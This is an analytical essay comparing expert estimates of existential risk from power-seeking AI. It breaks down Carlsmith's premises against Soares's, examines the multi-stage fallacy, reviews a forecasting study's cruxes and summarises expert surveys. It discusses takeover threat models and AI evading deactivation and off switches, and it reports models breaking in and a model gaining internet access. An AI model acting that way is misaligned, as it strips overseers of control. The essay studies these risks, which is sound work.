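| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
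| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest, although everyone had read the same report. An overall estimate can also hide a reviewer's views on individual premises. Wallace's 2% is below Carlsmith's 5%, but only because Wallace, a philosopher, gave the technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2070. If it does arrive by then, his estimates imply about a 17% chance of disempowerment and Carlsmith's about 8%.

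AI has advanced so much since these reviews that the timelines premise now looks much more likely to be true than most of the reviewers thought. Setting it to 100% for everyone and changing nothing else would still leave Garfinkel's overall estimate just above 1% and Soares's at 81%. An earlier arrival might also change the probabilities of the other premises, since it leaves less time to prepare.

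### Splitting the gap between Carlsmith and Soares

Soares gave his six numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and they multiply to 69%. That is 13.4 times Carlsmith's product. Because each estimate is a product, this ratio is itself the product of six smaller ratios, one for each premise. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(P_Soares / P_Carlsmith) = ln(s₁/c₁) + ln(s₂/c₂) + … + ln(s₆/c₆)

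Here s₁ is Soares's probability for timelines, c₁ is Carlsmith's, and so on down the list.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio | Logarithm | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 0.268 | 10% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 0.223 | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 0.811 | 31% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 0.379 | 15% |
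| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 0.865 | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 0.051 | 2% |
| Total | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 | 2.598 | 100% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for nearly two-thirds of the gap. The same two premises account for about 84% of the gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad. Thorstad, also a philosopher, thinks the case for instrumental convergence is too weak, an objection unrelated to takeoff. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence claim, and that none of the claim's leading defences establishes one.

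Dividing the gap on a logarithmic scale has an advantage over using percentage points, which depend on whose numbers one starts from. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's view of alignment difficulty, his estimate would rise by about six points, from 5.1% to 11.6%. If Soares adopted Carlsmith's, his would fall by 38 points, from 69% to 31%. Both estimates change by a factor of 2.25, so the logarithmic share is the same in either direction. But the shares apply only to the premises as Carlsmith wrote them. If one belief influences several premises, there is no unique way to calculate how much of the gap it explains.

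### Where takeoff enters

None of the six premises is about takeoff. Carlsmith distinguishes five things people mean by a dramatic takeoff: that it is fast, that it breaks with past trends, that it leaves one group far ahead, that AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, and that a single system improves itself. He assumes none of these. He thinks each could make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them.

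Assumptions about takeoff speed still affect the estimates. Carlsmith gave disempowerment 40%, partly because he thinks a trillion dollars of damage needn't grow into a complete loss of human power, especially in slower takeoffs. Aschenbrenner gave only 20%, because he thought people could correct misbehaving AI fairly easily unless takeoff was extremely fast or many systems kept up a deception together for a long time. Soares gave 95%, because he thinks few systems will be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. He suggests that a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds could accomplish some task for which a million hours by six-year-olds might be useless, and that AI could pass the equivalent point in a weekend.

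If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, Carlsmith would expect research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but he doubted that it would happen, since an AI would have to fall within a very narrow range of ability to do that much harm and no more. Their disagreement about how society would respond is therefore partly a disagreement about whether AI ability will increase sharply.

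A made-up example shows how much influence a belief can have without being a premise. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a one-third chance. They also think that takeoff speed affects three of Carlsmith's premises, in such a way that each still averages out to his figure:

| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 85% | 55% | 65% |
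| Disempowerment | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Overall risk, with Carlsmith's other numbers | 20% | 1.6% | 7.8% |

By this person's estimates, a fast takeoff is about 12 times as dangerous as a slow one, but a reader couldn't tell that from the six averages alone.

Those three premises account for 79% of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares, so if takeoff affects only them, it can explain at most that much. It probably explains much less, since the two also disagree about how hard alignment is and how sensibly people would behave. Soares thinks that AI's contribution to AI research might determine whether the final stage lasts three months or three years. According to his colleague Bensinger's summary of his replies, he thinks this difference matters much less for survival than how well prepared people are when that stage begins. The narrow range between harmless and deadly AI therefore seems to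 matter more to Soares than the length of takeoff.

### Whether splitting the risk into steps makes it look too small

Soares also objects to the method. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will avoid extreme probabilities, so each extra step tends to cut the answer roughly in half. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, and Soares worries that it comes mostly from avoiding extreme probabilities. He and others call this the *multi-stage fallacy*. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and got a very low probability.

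People fall for the fallacy because they forget to update their estimates of the later stages. If the early stages have come true, whatever caused them probably makes the later ones likely too. Trump's success in the early stages, for example, was evidence that he was an effective campaigner. In the takeoff example above, multiplying the averages gives 5.1%, but the correct figure is 7.8%. High-impact failures are more common in fast takeoffs, so someone who learns that such a failure has happened should raise their probability of a fast takeoff, and therefore of disempowerment.

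Carlsmith discusses the problem in the report and adds a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. Soares's own estimates came to 77% with the three premises and 69% with the six, and he thought both were too low. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

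Carlsmith's main reply is that some conclusions do require many things to happen. For example, someone is very unlikely to win the lottery and then immediately be eaten by a shark while being struck by lightning. Using fewer premises can hide these steps, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely. He thinks a good argument should divide the question where the real uncertainties lie, and if a single factor makes several premises more likely, that factor should become a premise itself.

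The fallacy can explain only part of the gap between Carlsmith's estimate and Soares's. If Carlsmith had estimated each premise's probability without assuming that the earlier premises were true, the chance that all six are true could be far more than 5%, but it couldn't exceed 40%, his lowest figure for any premise. Soares's estimate is 69%, so the rest of the gap must come from different beliefs about the premises, or from catastrophes that the premises leave out.

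Soares also objects to how Carlsmith's argument is framed. It treats catastrophe as requiring six things to go wrong, so humanity survives if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks it is more natural to ask what survival requires, and suggests at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and handle it competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar criticism and wanted the report to focus more on how humanity could reach safety. Carlsmith replied that the objection depends on whether survival really requires all three conditions, since people might, for example, solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years. That seems right, but the same question applies to his own six conditions. Neither list is neutral, so it is worth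 trying both and comparing the results.

Very low probabilities are a particular problem because a single one can determine the whole product. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty a 0.1% chance, but if he allowed even a 10% chance that Carlsmith's 40% was right, his figure would have to be at least 4%. A comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* suggests being more hesitant about very low probabilities in a chain than about very high ones, which is sensible for anyone unsure whether they have understood a premise as its author meant it.

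Researchers disagree about whether breaking a risk into steps produces better estimates. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* describes a method that divides the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into scenarios and asks experts about the parts. A commenter guessed that asking the same experts directly about the yearly damage would be more accurate. Krys, defending the method, replied that experts in its workshops had preferred narrower questions, but treated whether the answers can be combined reliably as a separate issue. Experts may well find each step easier to judge and still get the total wrong, especially if nobody tells them how the steps are related.

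Carlsmith told Soares that he hoped to try versions of the argument built around factors that could affect several premises at once, such as takeoff, timelines and civilizational competence. Reviewers of such a model would have to estimate how likely a fast takeoff is and how dangerous AI would be with and without one, which are estimates the six-premise version does not include.

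## What opposed forecasters found when they searched for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to forecast how likely various events were, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if each one happened. The study followed up on the institute's 2022 tournament. Karger and colleagues reported that AI specialists and superforecasters in that tournament had failed to change each other's minds.

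Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the specialists had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to test these explanations. They ran it as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

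### How the two groups worked

The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers, or generalists who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this could be the most important century, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the opposing group. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

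Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. All but one of the 37 resolve by 2030.

The study counted only extinction, or a collapse lasting a million years, as an existential catastrophe. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive wouldn't qualify, so these estimates aren't directly comparable with Christiano's 22%. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that don't kill everyone.

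The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20% during the study, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate itself caused only some of this movement. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, cited how seriously people were now taking AI or how likely governments were to regulate it. These three had changed their minds about how well society would respond to AI rather than about takeoff.

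Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. It isn't unusual for such projects to end without clear agreement. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in an adversarial collaboration reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and the rest said it was complicated. The AI study later appeared in the journal Risk Analysis as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), with the "limits" of adversarial collaboration replacing its "potential and pitfalls" in the subtitle.

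### The question that should narrow the gap most

There are 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant. For 49 of these pairs, the question that should most reduce their disagreement, among those that resolve by 2030, is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation will conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can copy themselves without human help, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. No other question is best for more than seven pairs.

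The median pair on this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator reaches this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if an evaluator does | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if none does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

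Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should narrow this gap by about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5. But 5% is the reduction on VOD's logarithmic scale, and they seem to have applied it to the gap in points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly, using the pair's compromise probability of 22%, gives 21.7 points, so nearly all of the disagreement remains either way.

Blake and Yael wouldn't both move toward each other either, because Blake's estimate would barely change whatever happened. The gap would narrow only if no evaluator reached the conclusion, because Yael would then be somewhat reassured that several more years of progress hadn't produced these abilities. If an evaluator did reach it, the gap would widen to 30 points.

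Many sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% but gave the event only a 1% chance. A sceptic called Kim would go from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that one mistake or one ill-tempered person might then be enough to release an AI that nobody could track down. When the researchers recalculated the question's VOI for sceptics using the concerned group's forecasts of how likely the event was, the median rose about 120-fold. The question therefore has a low VOI for sceptics mainly because they consider the event so unlikely.

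The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Eight of the 11 would become more worried, but Ume's forecast would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned AI with these abilities would be unlikely to reveal them in a test, so one that did was probably aligned.

The question's wording also sets a high bar for a yes. Two concerned participants thought evading deactivation would be much harder than the rest of the test. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that, for models built to run on specialised hardware, part of the test would take a team of human engineers. The answer could therefore be no even if an evaluator found very worrying abilities by 2030.

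### Questions close to takeoff

None of the 37 questions is directly about takeoff speed or whether alignment will keep up with sudden gains in ability. The first four in this table come closest. The others concern dangerous abilities, alignment, policy and war. Where a cell has two probabilities or two VOI scores, the concerned group's median comes first. VOI and VOD are percentages of their maximum, and a positive VOD means the answer should bring the groups closer together.

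| Question | Chance of yes | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk if yes / if no | VOI | VOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output exceeds its previous record by over 15% in a year by 2070 | 43% / 2% | 26% / 20% | 0.50% / 0.10% | 8.93% / 0.02% | −5.34% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys AI that is better at writing AI | 10% / 2% | 30% / 21% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 0.40% / 0.03% | 1.58% |
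| Computing power needed for the best result on a major benchmark falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 0.06% / 0.00% | 1.43% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| An evaluator finds that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
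| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |
| People who have thought carefully about alignment mostly agree on a theoretical solution | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 1.51% / 0.01% | −1.95% |
| The US adopts at least five of 12 proposed AI policies | 36% / 50% | 18% / 28% | 0.10% / 0.14% | 0.44% / 0.02% | 0.05% |
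| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 2.04% / 0.00% | 2.11% |

The figures in a row can come from different people, so they needn't fit together as one person's beliefs would.

The concerned group expected to learn much less from questions about takeoff that resolve by 2030 than from those about alignment or war, partly because participants thought rapid self-improvement was unlikely so soon. The answers to the takeoff questions would also change the group's forecasts less. A hundredfold gain in efficiency within a month would raise its median forecast to 32%, whereas a theoretical solution to alignment would cut it to 2%. The policy question scored about the same as the one about AI writing AI.

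The efficiency question's low rank may reflect who happened to take part. To test this, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of 11 from the same participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. In these samples, the efficiency question was about as informative as many others. The concerned group's top two questions, on world output and on alignment researchers, kept their places, but most of the ranking for the sceptics was noise.

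Near-term economic growth seems to be a weak crux because more than half of each group thought it irrelevant to AI risk. Many also found 4% growth unsurprising, since the US had exceeded it in the late 1990s without advanced AI.

The answers to the two questions about rapid self-improvement should bring the groups slightly closer. Nearly everyone agreed that either event would be a bad sign, and the concerned group would be a little less worried if neither had happened by 2030. But the answer to the question about alignment researchers should push the groups further apart. For that question's median pair, the concerned participant, Riley, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and to 33.8% if they didn't, while the sceptic, Claire, would stay at one in a billion either way. Both think the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, so the expected gap between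 them grows from 30 points to about 33.

### Why the growth question scores so high

For the concerned group, the question about 15% growth was 3.7 times as informative as the best question resolving by 2030. The two groups' forecasts of this growth don't overlap. The lowest in the concerned group was 15%, and the highest among sceptics was 11.2%. Across all 22 participants, forecasts of this growth correlated with forecasts of catastrophe at 0.72. This looks like good evidence that takeoff is the main crux.

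However, the question mixes the timing of powerful AI with the speed of its economic effects. A person could answer no because they expect powerful AI only after 2070, or because they expect it by 2040 but think it will transform the economy slowly. The question also runs for 40 years longer than the others, so forecasters have much more time to learn something from it.

The question also doesn't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one in Christiano's sense. World output would have to grow by more than 15% a year to double in either four years or one, so the answer would be yes in both cases. In Yudkowsky's scenario, growth stays ordinary until everyone suddenly dies, so the answer would be no, and he could give the same low forecast as a sceptic for the opposite reason.

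Participants disagreed about whether explosive growth would indicate a higher risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimate of the risk, eight would lower it and four wouldn't change it. The concerned group split five to six. Vincent would put the risk at 60% with such growth and about 14% without it, because economically useful AI and AI that could end the world probably have a lot in common. Stella would put it at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it. The question's rules exclude anything produced by AI outside human control, so Stella took a yes answer to mean that people had found a way to control very powerful AI.

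By the VOI formula, the question scores about 19% of the maximum for Vincent and 18% for Stella, even though the same news would move them in opposite directions. Such opposite shifts explain how the group's median VOI can be 8.93% when its two conditional medians, 26% and 20%, are so close. Someone who personally held those median beliefs would have a VOI of about 0.5%. The high score therefore shows that concerned people would learn a lot about the risk from explosive growth, not that they think such growth is dangerous.

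### What the groups expect in the long run

Because no question resolving by 2030 explained much of the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked at the participants' longer-run expectations. They think four beliefs drive much of the disagreement:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than people in all relevant areas;
- how often AI will develop goals that could lead to human extinction;
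- whether killing everyone will remain hard, even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

They drew this list from the participants' forecasts and arguments, and did not measure how much each belief contributes.

Beliefs about how long AI will take to surpass people by a wide margin are largely beliefs about takeoff. Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics said it would never happen.

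The sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. Some important tasks might resist automation for a long time, as with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind AI that works only with information, and developers might run out of useful training data. People might choose not to use the technology widely. The sceptics gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Most of these reasons concern physical ability and adoption, so they are closer to economic takeoff speed than to sharp capability generalisation. The two groups also differ by centuries, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about months and years.

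The groups are closer on whether AI will eventually do great harm. The researchers asked about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale:

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
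| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.) Many sceptics therefore expect much the same sort of trouble, but later. Slower progress is a natural explanation for the delay, but it can't easily explain why the two groups differ so much more on the most lethal outcomes. By 2100, the concerned group's estimate for the whole set is about five times the sceptics'. For the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years it is 32 times as high, at 32% against 1%, and for existential catastrophe it is about 170 times as high. A delay should reduce all of these estimates, so the wider gaps probably come from different beliefs about the goals and abilities a dangerous AI would have.

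Blake argued that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but have never tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI might kill everyone without having that as its goal, either to take the resources people live on or to make sure they couldn't retaliate. Kim saw a tension in such scenarios, because an AI strong enough to kill everyone has little reason to fear people, while one weak enough to fear them might fail to kill them all. None of these arguments depends much on how fast AI becomes that powerful.

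How hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone depends partly on takeoff speed. Sceptics pointed to isolated places such as Iqaluit, a Canadian town accessible only by air or sea, and to the millions of subsistence farmers in Papua New Guinea. Pascal, a concerned participant, suggested asking whether an AI could kill everyone using less than 0.1% of its resources. Pascal thought this unlikely after 30 years of 15% growth, barring radical new technologies, but fairly likely after more than 30 years of 30% growth. After 30 years, world output would be about 66 times today's at 15% growth and about 2,600 times today's at 30%. Flint, a sceptic, agreed that their estimate would change if an AI could kill everyone with such a small share of its resources.

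Stella, though concerned about AI, said one of the sceptics' best arguments was that gradual progress might produce many AI systems of similar ability, with an interest in upholding the existing order. A misaligned system would then have to defeat the other systems as well as people.

Views on society's response had less to do with takeoff speed. One sceptic, James, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to each new harm. Concerned participants answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that competition would push developers to take risks in the meantime.

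### Disagreements that go beyond AI

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

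They also disagreed about whether extinction or survival would require many things to happen. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics list the steps that would lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the steps that would lead to survival. Soares made almost the same complaint about Carlsmith's six premises.

In one call, Wesley, a concerned forecaster, compared humanity to a driver whose accelerator is stuck while the engine keeps getting more powerful. Wesley couldn't say how the driver would crash but expected a crash. Blake accepted that a crash was possible but thought forecasting extinction by 2100 was like naming the tenth of a mile where it would happen. Blake expected the world's complexity to upset any detailed prediction. Wesley couldn't see why nearly all the unpredicted outcomes should be good.

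The expectation of slow change is a general version of a belief about takeoff, and it probably influenced the sceptics' forecasts of economic growth. Distrust of long theoretical arguments, by contrast, could lower a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe however fast they expected AI to advance.

Answers to the question about alignment researchers show how little the groups trusted each other's reasoning. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people they trusted would change their minds only if convincing new evidence had appeared, and so weren't simply deferring to their friends.

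### How far the findings reach

The highest final estimate in the study was 55%, so no participant finished nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky. The results therefore bear on why sceptics and moderates disagree, but hardly on why moderates and pessimists do. The study also can't show how common the sceptical and moderate views are, because its 22 participants were recruited for their disagreement.

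The conditional forecasts are also fragile, and the researchers had to calculate those that assumed a negative answer. Ten minutes may not be enough time to make such a forecast. One question was about two AI-caused disasters in succession, each killing many people or doing enormous damage. The concerned group's median estimate of risk after such disasters was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. The one-hour figure is lower than the group's estimate without the disasters.

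People may not know how they would react to events. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, but some made large changes during the study because of the attention governments and the public were giving AI.

The researchers didn't ask how anyone would react to several events together. An AI that writes better AI without being asked would make a hundredfold efficiency gain more likely, and probably an alarming result from METR as well. If all three happened by 2030, they might persuade many sceptics that takeoff had begun. We can't estimate that combined effect from the separate answers, because the events are correlated and a sceptic might explain away one of them but not all three.

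### What has happened since

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The specialists were closer on this question but were not more accurate overall.

Events have most clearly overtaken the 2023 study's question about new mathematics, which was whether an AI system would be responsible, by 2030, for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. For the question to resolve as yes, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that prompts to an AI had produced the key pieces of the proof.

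The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. Of the eight concerned participants who answered, seven said a yes would make them more worried and one said it would make them less worried. But the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe is lower after a yes (20%) than after a no (about 24%), presumably because the one dissenter's estimate would have changed so much. Six of the nine sceptics wouldn't have changed their estimates, and the group's median was 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. So a result that astonished mathematicians should have barely changed most of these sceptics' estimates.

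Another question, which may be close to resolving yes, was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or getting around its developers' restrictions. The concerned group gave this a 30% chance and the sceptics 5%, and nine of the 11 sceptics said it would make them more worried. OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, is similar. But a temporary pause may not count as an attempt to disable a system, and the model's behaviour may not count as power-seeking.

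The break-ins by Anthropic's models are not enough to settle the METR question. An evaluator would have to conclude that models can also copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation, and the models that broke in never tried to hide what they had done.

The concerned group would watch the estimates of five alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares. If fewer than three of them halve their estimates by 2030, the group's median estimate of catastrophe would rise to 32%, and the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%. Christiano's estimate seems to have risen since 2023, so unless he reverses course, three of the other four would have to halve theirs.

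## Surveys and joint statements on why experts disagree

The 2023 forecasting study examined 22 people in detail, too few to show which beliefs go with high or low estimates of AI risk in the wider field. Larger surveys can show this, but only for the beliefs their questions cover.

### A survey that left takeoff out

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field took the statements from the most common objections that AI researchers raised to the standard arguments for existential risk in 42 earlier interviews.

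None of the survey's statements is about takeoff in any sense. The closest, that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, concerns when powerful AI arrives, not how quickly it advances afterwards. The survey therefore can't show how takeoff ranks against other cruxes. The omission is weak evidence that AI researchers outside the safety field seldom think about the risk in terms of takeoff, since it apparently wasn't among their most common objections.

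Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first tended to say that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner and knew less about safety research. People in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The beliefs that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned are close to being conclusions about the risk, so we would expect them to go with the rest. The link between beliefs about goals, drives and off switches is more useful to know.

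The average ratings show where safety researchers and academics differ most (5 means strong agreement):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 1.32 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 1.17 |
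| Some AIs may have a welfare that people should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 1.00 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 0.52 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation and control drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 0.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 0.15 |

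The two groups nearly agree that dangerous drives will emerge, but disagree much more about whether people could shut the AI down. Beliefs about takeoff may partly explain this. People who expect gradual progress can imagine a long period in which the off switch works and operators learn when to use it, while those who expect a sharp gain may think the switch will fail before anybody knows they need it. But the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people, most of whom Field recruited through a single fellowship programme.

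Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and those who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation in answers), and it may arise because worried people read more about safety. Respondents' opinions also barely changed after they read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or technology. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent far longer on the opposing arguments and weren't persuaded either.

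### Arguments from a podcast

Survey designers choose the possible reasons for disagreement in advance. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025; revised September 2026) avoids this by analysing what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Language models summarised each guest's views and broke the arguments into five kinds of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and values. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their work and made the final decision.

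The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In the 7,526 pairs whose conclusions contradicted each other, the models looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a *root* if it didn't depend on any other clash in the pair. A root is similar to a crux, since settling it should also settle whatever depends on it.

On average, 40% of the root disagreements between two guests were about causal claims, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, 11% about values and 4% about definitions. Forecasts made up only 11% of the premises, so guests disagreed about them disproportionately often. An earlier abstract of *Why They Disagree* used four kinds of premise, with no separate one for forecasts, and traced the dispute to causal premises about design and emergence in complex systems.

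On the design view, an AI is an artefact like a jet engine, whose makers decide its purpose and can find and fix its faults. Humans want to dominate each other because natural selection favoured it, the argument goes, and nobody has a reason to build that drive into a machine. On the emergence view, an AI's abilities and goals come out of a training process that its makers don't fully understand, much as drivers' decisions can produce a traffic jam that none of them wants. A desire for power could appear even if nobody built it in. The two sides disagree about what training causes, and they could disagree about that however fast AI progresses.

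Koçak and colleagues also grouped the arguments by the question they address:

| Question | Optimistic arguments | Pessimistic arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep it under control? | 29 | 35 | 64 |
| How quickly can decisive AI capability emerge? | 21 | 35 | 56 |
| Is advanced AI humanity's protector or its successor? | 20 | 16 | 36 |
| Is precaution premature or overdue? | 19 | 13 | 32 |
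| Is the danger human misuse or autonomous AI? | 12 | 16 | 28 |

The takeoff category comes second, but it covers much more than takeoff. Ten of its optimistic arguments are that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, which is mostly about timing. Another is that AI gives little help to people who want to build biological weapons. If we count only the arguments about gradual development, limits on self-improvement, self-improving AI and progress that is faster than safety work, about 27 of the 216 remain.

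One comparison seems to give takeoff a larger role. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the risk below 1%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. The models found seven disagreements between their arguments. One root disagreement was whether superintelligence will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four of the others supposedly depended on it.

The premises don't support that result. LeCun says that superintelligence will come through a series of slightly smarter systems. The models matched this with Yampolskiy's claim that AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and interact with malicious people, but the two claims could both be true. Yampolskiy's main argument is that permanent control would require enormously complex software to run for a century or more without a single bug, and he could still hold this while accepting everything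 LeCun says about gradual progress. So at least some of the four clashes attributed to gradualness don't depend on it.

The investor Marc Andreessen objected that arguments for existential risk contain no testable claims and are self-contradictory. Takeoff was not among the roots of disagreement in the models' comparison of him with Yudkowsky.

The method could mislead in other ways. A single argument can appear in dozens of pairs, so a common position has a large effect on the percentages. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one premise that the guest never stated. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they did not check the later steps, in which the models looked for clashes and their roots. The percentages also give every dispute equal weight, though a guest's estimate of the risk might depend almost entirely on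 one forecast and hardly at all on four causal claims.

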